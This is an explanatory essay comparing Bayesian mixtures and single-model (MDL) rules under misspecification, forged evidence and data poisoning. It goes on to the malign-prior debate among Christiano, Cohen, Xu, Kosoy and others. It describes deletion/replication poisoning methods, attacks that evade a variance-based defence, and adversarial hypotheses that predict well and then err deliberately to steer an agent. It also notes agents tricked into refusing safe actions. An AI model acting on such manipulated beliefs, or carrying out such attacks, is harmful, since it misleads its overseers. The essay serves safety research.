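In the coin example, none of the learner's hypotheses is correct. Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that Bayesian and MDL learners can also miss a good hypothesis in their hypothesis class, however much data they get.

The learner has to predict a label, 0 or 1, from an endless list of binary features. Each candidate classifier outputs one feature. One good classifier is wrong on a random 20% of examples, and all the others are bad. In one version of the problem, every bad classifier guesses at random on the 70% of examples that are "hard" and is right on the other 30%, so each is wrong 35% of the time overall.

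Bayes' rule needs probabilities, but a classifier outputs only a label. Grünwald and Langford use a standard method to turn each classifier into a probability model, which assumes that the classifier errs at a fixed but unknown rate that is the same for all examples. This assumption is false, so the class of models is misspecified. The good classifier, which has an error rate of 20%, still gives the model in the class with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution.

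With 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard. A given bad classifier gets all of these right with probability 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, but there are infinitely many bad classifiers, so one of roughly the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ probably does. Under a prior that falls off about as slowly as 1/k for the k-th classifier, describing this lucky one takes about 7,000 bits, and it has no mistakes to record. The good classifier takes almost no bits to describe, but it has made about 2,000 mistakes, and recording where they are takes about 7,220 bits. MDL therefore selects the lucky classifier, which will be wrong on 35% of new examples. With more data, the lucky classifier soon makes a mistake, but by then another one further down the list has made none.

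In general, if the good classifier's error rate is μ, the lucky one wins whenever its own error rate is below half of

H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ)

The gap is largest at μ = 20%, where the learner's error rate can come arbitrarily close to 36%. The probability of this failure tends to one as the amount of data grows. It occurs even if the good classifier starts with, say, 99% of the prior weight, a prior that would guarantee success if the class were well specified.

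The full mixture fails too. To prove this, Grünwald and Langford make the bad classifiers wrong on slightly more than half of the hard examples, so a vote among them does not cancel out their errors. They also prove that, for any class of classifiers, the mixture's long-run average error rate is at most H(μ), the binary entropy of the best classifier's error rate μ. If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, the mixture can be wrong at most about 8% of the time, and in this construction it can be wrong about 4% of the time. At μ = 20% the ceiling is 72%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of random guessing.

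The proof depends on a slowly falling prior and an unlimited supply of classifiers. With a steeper prior, the failure needs a smaller μ and the gap is smaller, and with a simple enough class of classifiers the failure disappears. Grünwald and Langford also concede that statisticians mostly use their conversion for classifiers with real-valued outputs, such as neural networks, and that whether the result extends to those is an open question. So the theorem shows that unlimited data and a high prior weight on a good hypothesis are not enough to prevent this failure, but it doesn't show that ordinary classifiers fail in this way.

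A stronger preference for simplicity would have avoided the failure. Grünwald and Langford prove that a learner finds a classifier as good as the best in the class if it minimises

(error rate on the data) + √[ (ln(1/prior weight) + ln m) / 2m ]

where m is the number of examples. In the case above, the lucky classifier scores about 0.49. The good one scores about 0.22 if its prior weight is one half, so the learner picks it. This is still a way of choosing a single hypothesis, but it doesn't treat a bit of description as equal to a bit of error.

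Enlarging the class is less reliable. Adding every possible average of the hypotheses would make the posterior converge, but Grünwald and Langford say it may converge on an average that makes more mistakes than the good classifier, despite having a smaller KL divergence from the truth.

### When the mixture fits better than any of its members

Critics could call the classification problem artificial, so Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. They used simulations and did not prove a theorem.

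In their main experiment, there are 50 possible predictors, and the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. The learner has to work out how many predictors to use and what their coefficients are. Its hypotheses all assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere, but half of the data points have no noise, with every predictor and the outcome exactly zero, and the other half have noise with twice the average variance. The noiseless points cause the failure, even though the learner's hypotheses include the correct formula and these points fit it exactly. Without them, when the noise really is constant, the Bayesian learner does very well.

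With them, the posterior moves to hypotheses with far too many predictors. Until the sample reaches about 100 points, the squared error is about three times that of the best hypothesis, and the learner overestimates the accuracy of its predictions. It eventually recovers, but takes much longer with 100 possible predictors than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a strong sign, though not a proof, that it would never recover with unlimited predictors. Predicting with only the most probable number of predictors gives slightly worse results than averaging over all of them.

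The result is puzzling because the mixture has a guarantee that holds even when the class is misspecified. The lower bound from the previous section, that the mixture gives the data a probability of at least w(h) · h(x), holds for every hypothesis h in the class. Taking logarithms gives:

total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of h + ln(1/w(h))

A predictor's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The mixture must do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in log loss, wherever the data came from. For any single regression hypothesis with the right noise level, a low log loss means a low squared error.

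This happens because the mixture isn't itself one of the hypotheses. At the noiseless points, the curves with too many predictors all pass close to zero, and the mixture predicts zero with much more confidence than the best single hypothesis does. This greatly reduces its log loss on half of the data. Its predictions on the other half are off, but this raises its log loss by a smaller amount. So the mixture has a lower log loss than the best hypothesis in the class, even though it consists mostly of much worse hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, since a lower log loss means a shorter code for the data.

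A learner can detect hypercompression, which is when the mixture predicts the data better than a hypothesis drawn from the prior by an implausibly large margin. If the prior and the hypotheses were right, the probability that the mixture's total log loss would be lower by K or more would be at most e^(−K). In one run, the mixture's lead after about 90 points put that probability below e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion. A good fit can therefore be evidence that something is wrong with the hypothesis class.

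### Learning more slowly

The usual repair is to give the data less influence. In a *tempered* posterior, a number η, called the learning rate, becomes an exponent on the likelihood:

tempered weight of h ∝ w(h) · h(x)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner never learns. For the single-model rule, tempering is the same as penalising complexity more heavily. The rule then minimises K(h)/η − log₂ h(x), so at η = 0.4 each bit of description counts as much as 2.5 bits of misfit.

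The hard part is choosing η. A Bayesian would naturally put a prior on η and learn it like anything else, but Grünwald and van Ommen found that this picks a value close to 1 and doesn't help. It rewards the low log loss that hypercompression produces. Their alternative, *SafeBayes*, scores each candidate η as follows:

1. Go through the data in order. Before each point, compute the tempered posterior from the points so far.
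2. Imagine drawing one hypothesis at random from that posterior and predicting the next point with it alone. Record the expected log loss.
3. Add up these losses over all the points, and choose the η with the smallest total.

A randomly drawn hypothesis gains nothing from mixing, so its expected loss is low only if most of the posterior weight is on hypotheses that predict well individually. In the regression experiment, SafeBayes usually set η to about 0.4. It then needed about twice as many points as a learner with a correct class to reach the same accuracy, as one would expect when half of the points carry almost no information. When the class was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes in the main experiment and better in another.

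SafeBayes has several limits. Its convergence theorem assumes that any two hypotheses' probabilities for the same observation differ by at most a fixed factor, which isn't true in ordinary regression. The theorem also applies to the average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one. The method has to process the data again for every candidate η. And it only helps the learner find the best hypothesis it already has, so in the leak example the learner would still settle on the rain model. Grünwald and van Ommen accept this limit and say that if the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence is bad at the task, the designer has to change the hypotheses or the measure of fit.

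No fixed η solves the coin learner's problem either. At η = 0.4, a gap of 100 after 10,000 tosses still gives odds of about 10 million to 1. The learner would stay near the even average only if η shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of tosses.

Grünwald and van Ommen did not know how often their kind of misspecification occurs in real data. *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) suggests that it isn't rare, at least in work on networks. The paper used a version of SafeBayes on models that place the members of a network in a geometric space and predict links from their positions. In every real network tested, the best η was below 1.

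Statisticians have not agreed on how to set the learning rate. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) lists several competing methods, including one that matches the information gained from the data and one that calibrates the width of the uncertainty ranges, and adds another. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) gives the learning rate its own posterior, based on how well the resulting predictions do on a calibration sample. Jewson points out that a single learning rate can't, in general, correct the stated uncertainty about every parameter at once. An agent may then be overconfident about one quantity and too cautious about another.

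### Is MDL safer when no hypothesis is true?

Supporters of MDL sometimes say that it has an advantage here. In Bayesian inference, a hypothesis's weight is the probability that it is true, which is hard to make sense of when we know every hypothesis is false. MDL compares code lengths instead, and one hypothesis can give a shorter code for the data than another even if both are false.

Hutter calls the claim that MDL, unlike Bayes, works without a true hypothesis "exaggerated". A learner can use MDL in this situation, but it may not give good results. Hutter notes that some theorems show it does, for example when hypotheses in the class come arbitrarily close to the truth, but that similar theorems exist for Bayes. He thinks MDL works only if the truth is at least close to some hypothesis.

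The failures above support him. In Grünwald and Langford's problem, MDL and the single most probable classifier stay at the bad error rate, as the mixture does. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* adds that even with a finite number of model families, MDL may select arbitrarily bad ones until the sample is fairly large, though it eventually selects the best one. Hypercompression also undermines the code-length argument for the more refined forms of MDL, because their code lengths are almost the same as the mixture's. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that a short code of this kind doesn't show that any hypothesis in the class describes the data well.

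On log loss, the mixture is safer than the single-model rule because, for any sequence of data, its total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most ln(1/w(h)), where w(h) is the prior weight of h. The single-model rule has no equivalent guarantee. Take the coin hypotheses at 0.6 and 0.4 again, give 0.4 very slightly more prior weight, and let the tosses alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. Whenever the counts are equal, the single-model rule uses 0.4, and the next toss is heads. It then switches to 0.6, and the next toss is tails. It therefore gives every result a probability of 0.4, and its total log loss after 1,000 tosses is about 916, compared with about 714 for the mixture or either hypothesis alone. An adversary who controls the order of the data can thus make the single-model rule do worse than every hypothesis in its class, while the guarantee limits how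 much worse the mixture can do.

The single-model rule has a smaller advantage of its own. It always predicts with one of its hypotheses, so it can't hypercompress, and an engineer who has tested that hypothesis knows what the agent will predict. But this is only useful if the hypothesis is good, and the rule tends to choose a bad one in the misspecified problems above.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

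Another response is to allow incomplete hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian learner can't use "the chance of heads on each toss is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6" as a hypothesis, because it doesn't give an exact probability for each toss. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop, allows it. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges an action by its expected value under the worst distribution in the set.

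An agent with this hypothesis about the coin would turn down the $55 bet, because in the worst case, where heads has a chance of 0.4, the bet loses $15 on average. It would also turn down the same bet on tails. Seeing 55 heads in 100 tosses does not push the agent to either end of the range. The hypothesis is imprecise but true, because a fair coin lies within the range. So a class of hypotheses that can't contain a full description of the world may still contain a true partial one.

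Kosoy makes this argument in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about agents that learn to imitate a human. She expects such an agent's hypotheses to model only the parts of reality that its computing resources can handle. Earlier in the discussion, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, writes that he is "fairly uncertain" whether infra-Bayesianism can handle the case in which no hypothesis is true. Kosoy says that some details remain to be worked out, and that fully specifying the right prior over such hypotheses would be most of the work of building artificial general intelligence.

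Planning for the worst case can also make an agent too cautious. If a hypothesis leaves open whether an ordinary action leads to disaster, the agent will avoid the action however unlikely the disaster is. A wider set of distributions is more likely to contain the true one but gives less guidance, and the designer must still choose how wide to make it.

### Forged evidence

Forgery affects the two rules differently. Suppose an agent assumes its data is genuine and is considering two hypotheses, and an attacker wants it to believe the one with odds of 8 to 1 against it. If the forged evidence is four times as probable under that hypothesis as under the other, the odds against it fall to 2 to 1. If the evidence is 16 times as probable, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour.

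| Strength of the forged evidence | Hypothesis the single-model rule uses | Mixture's weight on the attacker's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original favourite | 0.11 |
| 4 to 1 | The original favourite | 0.33 |
| 16 to 1 | The attacker's | 0.67 |

The weak forgery doesn't change which model the single-model rule selects, but the strong one switches the selection entirely to the model it favors. In both cases, the mixture shifts some, but never all, of its weight toward that model. An attacker can also combine small forgeries. Two independent pieces of evidence at 4 to 1 have the same effect as one at 16 to 1, and the single-model rule's selection doesn't change until the second arrives.

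Which rule is safer depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose the agent acts only if it estimates the chance of harm at below 1%, and the attacker wants it to believe that a dangerous action is safe. Under the single-model rule, forged evidence slightly stronger than 8 to 1 is enough, because the estimated chance of harm then drops to zero. Under the mixture, the attacker must raise the weight on "safe" above 99%, which takes evidence stronger than 792 to 1.

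Suppose the action is safe, the odds against the hypothesis that it does harm are 10,000 to 1, and the attacker wants to stop the agent from acting. If the agent uses the mixture and refuses to act at a 1% chance of harm, the forged evidence has to favour the harm hypothesis by only about 101 to 1. Under the single-model rule, it has to favour that hypothesis by more than 10,000 to 1. With a strict safety threshold, an agent that uses the mixture is therefore harder to trick into a dangerous action but much easier to trick into refusing a safe one.

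The agent can defend itself by including forgery among its hypotheses. Suppose a report has an 80% chance of appearing if the attacker's hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so the report favors the hypothesis by 16 to 1. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that someone controls the channel and would send the report in either case, the chances become 82% and 14.5%, and the ratio falls to about 5.7 to 1. With starting odds of 8 to 1 against the attacker's hypothesis, the single-model rule doesn't switch to it, and the mixture's weight on it rises to 0.41 instead of 0.67. But the agent now gives less weight to honest reports as well, and it has to guess what a forger would do.

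A single bad reading can do a lot of damage if the hypotheses treat extreme values as nearly impossible. Suppose there are two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 1. A forged reading of 20 multiplies the odds for the second curve by about 300 million, enough to cancel out 39 genuine readings of exactly 0. Jewson traces this sensitivity to log loss, which grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero. Statisticians have long dealt with it by using distributions with heavier tails. With Cauchy curves, which have very heavy tails, the same forged reading multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Newer methods replace log loss with a measure that limits the influence of any one observation. These methods are somewhat less efficient when the data is genuine, and the designer has to choose the scale of the new measure because the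 mathematics doesn't determine it.

### Poisoning with real data

An attacker doesn't have to invent anything. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study an attacker who can only delete real observations or repeat them. If observation i appears k_i times in the altered data, the learner's posterior becomes:

altered weight of h ∝ w(h) · h(x₁)^(k₁) · h(x₂)^(k₂) · …

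In an untampered dataset, every observation has k = 1. Deleting an observation sets its k to 0, and duplicating it sets its k to 2. The result looks like the tempered posterior, except that each observation has its own exponent and the attacker sets it. The attacker chooses a target posterior and looks for the exponents that produce the posterior closest to it in KL divergence, with a limit on the total number of changes to avoid detection.

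To choose which observations to remove or repeat, the attacker compares each one's average log-probability under the learner's current posterior with its average under the target. Removing an observation helps if the average is higher under the current posterior, and repeating it helps if the average is higher under the target. The attacker needs only random samples from the two posteriors to estimate these averages. The problem is convex except that the exponents must be whole numbers, so a step-by-step search doesn't get stuck in a poor solution.

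Carreau and colleagues report that the attacker can substantially change the learner's beliefs with relatively little effort, and can shape them almost at will by accepting a greater risk of detection. By choosing the target carefully, the attacker can corrupt one conclusion and leave the others nearly unchanged, which makes the attack harder to notice. However, Carreau and colleagues assume that the learner doesn't consider the possibility of an attack and that the attacker knows both the learner's model and its data, though a real attacker would often know less.

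*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) describes attacks that target a summary of the posterior, such as its average, or the learner's decision, without having to specify a full target posterior. A designer can use the same calculations to check how robust a decision is. In the coin example with 55 heads and 45 tails, deleting 11 heads is enough to overturn odds of 58 to 1 and make 0.4 the most probable hypothesis. Tempering doesn't change the number of deletions needed when the prior weights are equal, because it shrinks the effect of every toss by the same proportion.

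Keeping more than one hypothesis can help reveal an attack. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes a defence called BayesClean, which monitors the variance of a Bayesian regression's predictions. In a synthetic example, the variance rose as the share of poisoned points increased from 2% to 10% and then 18%, because the poisoned points conflicted with the real ones.

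Copied data may not cause any such conflict. An attacker who duplicates all 100 coin tosses leaves the proportion of heads at 55% but squares the odds, raising them from 58 to 1 to about 3,300 to 1. This reduces disagreement within the mixture, so a defence that looks for rising uncertainty would not detect the copying.

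## How adversarial hypotheses can gain control under each rule

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that an agent can face adversaries even when nobody tampers with its data, because a prior that favours simple hypotheses also favours some that contain adversaries. A short program can describe a whole universe in which intelligent beings may evolve. Those beings may want the program to predict the agent's observations well, so that the agent will trust it later, when a false prediction would serve their aims.

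This is called the *malign prior* argument. It is strange and rests on rough estimates instead of proofs, but it gives a concrete account of where adversarial hypotheses could come from. It also led to a disagreement about whether a single model or an average over models better protects an agent from them.

### From a short program to an adversary

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in full. It uses Solomonoff's prior, which penalises long programs but not slow ones. The steps are:

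1. Some very short programs simulate universes with simple laws. In some of these universes life evolves, and eventually beings who make plans.
2. Each program also needs a rule for reading symbols out of its universe, such as "report the state of this cell every thousand steps". The symbols are the hypothesis's predictions.
3. The beings discover that their physics is simple, and infer that their universe has weight in the simplicity priors that reasoners elsewhere use. If they control the places that a simple rule would read, they control the predictions.
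4. They simulate other universes, look for agents that use such a prior for important decisions, and output what those agents will observe. The hypothesis predicts well and its posterior weight rises.
5. At a decision they care about, they output a false prediction that leads the agent to do what they want.

Xu estimates how short such a program could be with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. Programmers have written the Game of Life in as little as 6 bytes. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a reading rule, for a total of 16, and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. He estimates that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information. The weak point is the starting pattern, because nobody knows whether an 8-byte pattern can lead to intelligent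 life.

A short program keeps its weight only if it also predicts the data. Its main competitor is the true hypothesis, which describes the real universe and then has to say where in it the agent's sensors are. Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, compares the two lengths on the simplifying assumption that both universes have the same laws:

true hypothesis: K(laws) + K(starting conditions) + K(where the agent is)
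adversarial hypothesis: K(laws) + K(other starting conditions) + K(where the simulation of the agent is)

The laws cancel out, so if the starting conditions are about equally simple, the outcome depends on which location is easier to describe. Dai imagines a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of the agent's world, each with about the same weight as the original. But picking out one copy among a trillion can take about 40 bits, which would cut each copy's weight by a factor of about a trillion. Together, the copies would then weigh about as much as a single copy without that penalty, so running many simulations doesn't guarantee an advantage.

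The adversaries gain more by being selective. The laws of physics don't distinguish the sensors of an important decision-maker from any other location, so the true hypothesis needs extra bits to specify them. The adversaries care only about important decisions, and only about agents whose version of the prior happens to favour the adversaries' own universe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, the adversaries can put between a billion and a trillion times more weight on the data streams that matter to them, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

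Christiano thought it plausible that adversarial hypotheses start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the total weight, and that their share then tends to grow. If the adversaries exactly reproduce the mix of data that important decision-makers receive, no other predictor can do better on average across those decision-makers.

### Would the program be shorter with nobody inside?

Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then deliberately errs need not be longer than one which only predicts correctly. The program contains only the laws, the starting pattern and the reading rule. The plan to err comes from the beings' own reasoning, so it adds no length.

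Xu illustrates the idea with an invented programming language in which every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost anything in it is to put an ordinary program in quotation marks and add one command that runs it. Most short programs therefore bypass any safety features the new language has. Similarly, the shortest way to predict the agent's data may be to simulate someone who wants to predict it.

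Cohen objects that the beings must use some method to predict well, and that a program consisting of that method alone would be shorter, since it needs neither the beings nor their plan. Christiano replies that the method alone can be longer. A program of a few hundred bits can simulate beings who write a million-bit predictor, but specifying that predictor directly takes a million bits. Cohen's position therefore depends on the best methods having short descriptions, which Christiano doubts.

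Cohen also questions whether the beings could control the output. They can't see it, and for every program that writes a 1 at a given point there is an equally short one that writes a 0. Christiano accepts that they would have to guess. But they can prepare many places at once, and a guess that succeeds one time in a thousand reduces their hypothesis's weight only as much as adding about 10 bits to its program would. The true hypothesis also needs a rule for reading the output, and a rule that reads one particular camera on Earth is complicated.

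In the same exchange, Cohen put numbers on his doubts:

| What the hypothesis needs | Cohen's estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| Beings with aims evolve | 18 |
| The output starts only after they evolve | 18 |
| They guess correctly what controls the output | 40 |
| They decide to predict for important decision-makers elsewhere | 15 |
| They decide to make a false prediction | 5 |
| Total | 96 |
| A program that makes the same good predictions with nobody inside | 30 |

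On these figures the harmless program has about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as much weight. But Cohen's range for the third row ran from 18 to 150 bits, and he later lowered his estimate for that row to 25. Christiano noticed that the fourth and fifth rows imply that only about one civilisation in a million would try, which he found surprisingly low though not indefensible. The harmless program has to pick out "data on which someone bases an important decision", and he thought it extremely likely that the beings could find an output that is easier to describe. An error of 10 bits changes the ratio a thousandfold, and Cohen and Christiano differed by far more than 10 bits.

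### Penalising slow programs

Simulating a universe until it produces scientists takes an enormous number of steps, so one possible defence is a *speed prior*, which gives less weight to programs that run for a long time. Xu thinks it might help, though a universe with very fast inhabitants could still gain control.

Christiano finds, more generally, that a speed penalty can favour programs that contain reasoners. Exact physics may have a short description but take too long to run, while a fast approximation may be very long because it is full of special tricks. A program that contains a scientist can be short and still arrive at the fast approximation, since the scientist works it out from the physics. Christiano expects a penalty to work reliably only if it is so heavy that no program has time to reason.

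Vanessa Kosoy, in a review published with Xu's post, argues that the problem extends beyond Solomonoff's prior and requires three things: a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to work out what other civilisations might want, and hypotheses that describe the agent's inputs and outputs directly, as though the agent stood outside the world. The first two are hard to remove from a capable agent, so she thinks a robust defence probably has to change the third. An agent that treats itself as an ordinary physical object would assign a higher probability to being inside a robot, and would have less need to explain its situation by positing a simulator.

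### An attack, or a reasonable belief?

Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument because, if an ideal reasoner concludes that it may be in a simulation, perhaps people should take the possibility seriously too, and then nobody has attacked the reasoner. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he partly gives up this view. Solomonoff's prior doesn't assume that the predictor runs on a computer. Under this prior, the predictor's observations could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so it is an unlikely coincidence that they come from a decision-maker's sensors. People have no such coincidence to explain, because they already know that anything that makes predictions about the universe is part of it. The predictor's mistake gives adversaries an opening, because a simulator who cares only about decision-makers would explain the coincidence.

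Wyeth still doubts that they could use it. Their universe has to be simple, evolve life fairly early and have a lot of computing power to spare. The inhabitants have to care about what happens in other universes, and may have to coordinate with rival civilisations that they can barely reason about. The agent has to be able to work out what they want. Even then, Wyeth thinks the adversarial hypothesis has no large advantage at the start and loses weight over time. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

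A few months earlier, Matolcsi had argued in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior. He imagines that humanity must either fight an alien neighbour or give in to its demands, and asks an honest, superintelligent oracle which choice the president will approve of in ten years. By any normal calculation the answer is to fight. But simulating such a moment takes little compute, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It also concludes that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, and that the simulators will show it a regretful president if humanity fights. It therefore advises humanity to give in.

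Matolcsi identifies two faults. First, the oracle's evidence differs from everyone else's, because a simulator can save money by simulating only the oracle. A farmer on the border has much less reason to think he is in such a simulation. Second, and more seriously, the humans asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. The choice matters far more if the world is real, because then it affects real planets. Matolcsi would therefore act mostly as if he were in the real world, even if he thought a simulation was more likely.

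The argument's critics have shifted from calling it a confusion to asking how many bits each step requires, which nobody can reliably measure. Matolcsi and Wyeth doubt that the argument has much practical relevance in the near term, while Kosoy thinks the problem it describes would threaten any sufficiently powerful agent built in the usual way. None of this settles how much weight adversarial hypotheses would have. The comparison between the two rules depends on that weight and on how it is divided among those hypotheses.

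### Cohen and Christiano on the single-model rule

Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) presented a boxed agent that plans with its single most probable world-model. In the comments, Christiano suggested that adversarial hypotheses would probably take over the agent's prior for some time before the long-run guarantees applied. Cohen put the chance of this at about one in five for the version of the prior he was then using, and Christiano asked why his estimate was so low.

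Cohen replied that Christiano's argument was about a mixture of models. He could believe that adversaries would hold a significant share of the total weight, but under the single-model rule, one of them has to rank first. To do that, it must beat a program that uses the same prediction methods but contains no adversary. The adversarial program has a lower prior probability because it needs extra bits to specify the adversary and its aims.

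Christiano replied that he didn't see how the single-model rule helped. He argued that if the shortest way to predict well usually involves a reasoner with aims, the top hypothesis will usually contain one. He also suggested that picking the top hypothesis is much like drawing one at random from the prior, since some hypothesis will happen to be slightly more compressible than the rest.

This surprised Cohen, who had assumed that Christiano expected many adversaries with small shares of the posterior, none of them the largest. Cohen thought it likely that, in a mixture, a team of adversaries with a tenth, or even a fiftieth, of the posterior could take over the world. Under the single-model rule, he wrote, "if you're not first, you're last", and an adversary can't team up with the others.

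Which hypothesis ranks first depends on how the posterior is divided, so the top hypothesis isn't really a random draw. A hundred adversaries with 0.5% each hold half of the posterior, but none of them ranks first if the truth has 1%. If the top hypothesis were like a random draw, as Christiano suggests, a team with 2% of the posterior would have a 2% chance of supplying the agent's only model and a 98% chance of having no influence. That would still be an improvement over a mixture that such a team could reliably steer. With 90% of the posterior, the team would supply the model 90% of the time, and the rule would give little protection.

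### How a fiftieth of the posterior can decide

A team with 2% of the weight can't outvote anyone. It can decide an action only if the agent weighs outcomes by how good or bad they are. Suppose hypotheses with 98% of the posterior predict a gain of 1 from an action, the other 2% predict a loss of 100, and refusing is worth 0. The mixture's expected value for the action is:

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02

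The agent refuses to take the action, although it assigns almost all of its probability to hypotheses that support taking it. Under the single-model rule it would go ahead, unless the threatening hypothesis were the most probable one.

If the designer limits utilities to the range from 0 to 1, adversarial hypotheses with a combined posterior share of s can change the agent's choice only when the other hypotheses favour one option by less than s/(1 − s) on average.

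| Team's share of the posterior | Loss it must predict to outweigh a gain of 1, with no limit on utilities | Largest advantage it can overturn, with utilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 0.02 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | 0.000001 |

Unless predicted losses are limited, a hypothesis with a tiny share of the posterior can control the agent's choice by predicting a large enough loss. With a limit, a group of hypotheses that together hold 2% of the posterior can change the choice only when the other hypotheses rate the options as nearly equal.

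How common near-ties are depends on the scale. If 0 stands for human extinction and 1 for the best possible future, few everyday choices change the outcome by as much as 0.02, so a hypothesis with 2% probability that predicts extinction could decide most everyday choices. Similarly, if the first example is put on a scale where a loss of 100 is 0 and a gain of 1 is 1, gaining 1 instead of nothing is worth only about 0.01. A limit helps most when the scale fits the task, so that the outcomes of the agent's ordinary choices cover a good part of the range.

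Weighting decisions by their importance, as Matolcsi advises, reduces the influence of simulators only if the designer's values determine what is important. If a hypothesis can itself specify that a simulated choice has enormous consequences, the weighting gives that hypothesis more influence.

As long as an agent gives in to a threat by avoiding an action, it can't observe whether that action would lead to the predicted disaster, so the adversarial hypothesis loses no weight. Wyeth mentions this in the discussion of his post and notes that threats may stay credible for longer than promises. When a promised reward doesn't come, the agent gets evidence against the hypothesis that predicted it.

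*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI, which plans with a mixture over computable worlds, can be made to stick to any computable way of behaving that continues to bring in some reward, given the right universal prior. This "dogmatic" prior puts most of its weight on a hypothesis under which any deviation ends all reward for good, so AIXI never deviates and never learns that the hypothesis is false. The failure comes from an unfortunate choice of prior and involves no being in a simulation. Limiting rewards doesn't prevent it, because the dogmatic hypothesis has so much weight. The single-model rule would fail in the same way if such a hypothesis ranked first. The paper suggests extra exploration as a remedy, but here that means taking actions that would end all reward if the hypothesis were true.

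The main argument for averaging was that it gives weight to small groups of hypotheses. The 2% that predict a disaster may be adversarial, or they may be the only hypotheses that correctly predict a real danger. Neither the mixture nor the single-model rule, which ignores them either way, distinguishes between these cases.

### When adversaries err together or apart

In a simplified case that ignores stakes, the agent acts on whichever prediction has the most weight. In this case, the true model always predicts correctly, and so does each adversarial model until it makes one deliberate error, which rules it out.

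In the first case, the truth has 40% of the posterior and twelve adversaries have 5% each. The single-model rule uses the truth throughout and never errs. If all twelve adversaries make the same false prediction at the same moment, they outvote the truth by 60% to 40% and the mixture is wrong once. Almost all of them must do this together. If they err in two groups of six, one after the other, the first group loses by 30% to 70%. The second group then has 43% of the remaining weight against the truth's 57%, and loses too.

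In the second case, the truth has 9.1% and nine adversaries have 10.1% each. If the adversaries err at different times, the single-model rule can be wrong nine times, because each adversary may be the most probable model when it errs. The mixture is right the first eight times, because the adversaries that haven't yet erred still make the same prediction as the truth, and together they outweigh the one that errs. It is wrong only the ninth time, when the last adversary has slightly more weight than the truth.

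The nine adversaries can do better against the mixture if they coordinate. Six of them first err together and win the vote with 60.6% of the weight. With those six ruled out, two more err together and win by 20.2 points to the 19.2 held by the last adversary and the truth. The last adversary then beats the truth by 10.1 to 9.1. These three mistakes are the most that the majority-vote bound of log₂(1/w) allows when the truth starts with w = 9.1%.

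| Weights | When the adversaries err | Mistakes: single model | Mistakes: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth 40%, twelve at 5% | All together | 0 | 1 |
| Truth 40%, twelve at 5% | One at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Truth 9.1%, nine at 10.1% | All together | 1 | 1 |
| Truth 9.1%, nine at 10.1% | One at a time | Up to 9 | 1 |
| Truth 9.1%, nine at 10.1% | In groups of six, two and one | Up to 3 | 3 |

Cohen's argument applies to the first case, where the true hypothesis ranks first but the adversarial ones have more total weight. In the second case, where the true hypothesis ranks below many adversarial ones, the single-model rule can do much worse.

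The agent's rule also affects when an adversarial hypothesis benefits from a false prediction. Under the single-model rule, an adversary in second place gains nothing from one, because the agent ignores the prediction and the adversary still loses weight. It does better to wait until the adversary ahead of it has erred and dropped out. The errors then come one at a time, which is the most harmful pattern under this rule. Under the mixture, a small adversary that errs alone is outweighed by the other hypotheses and loses weight with little effect on the agent. It therefore does better to err when others do, which is the most harmful pattern under the mixture.

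In a later discussion of agents that learn to imitate a human, Cohen argued that adversaries would tend to choose the same moments for their errors, because some decisions matter much more than others. Spreading out their errors might help them as a group, for example by wearing out a human whom the agent consults whenever its hypotheses disagree, but no single adversary benefits from choosing a less important moment. Christiano answered that if many adversaries acting at once made discovery likely, competent ones would choose a moment when fewer others were acting.

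Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, suggested that adversarial hypotheses could all predict perfectly until the agent no longer consulted the true hypothesis, and then err together. Cohen replied that the adversaries live in separate hypotheses and can't communicate, so an impatient one can gain by acting first, leaving nothing for those that wait. Cohen also pointed out that the odds between an adversary and the true hypothesis stay the same while their predictions match. If the agent still consults the true hypothesis, waiting alone won't remove it.

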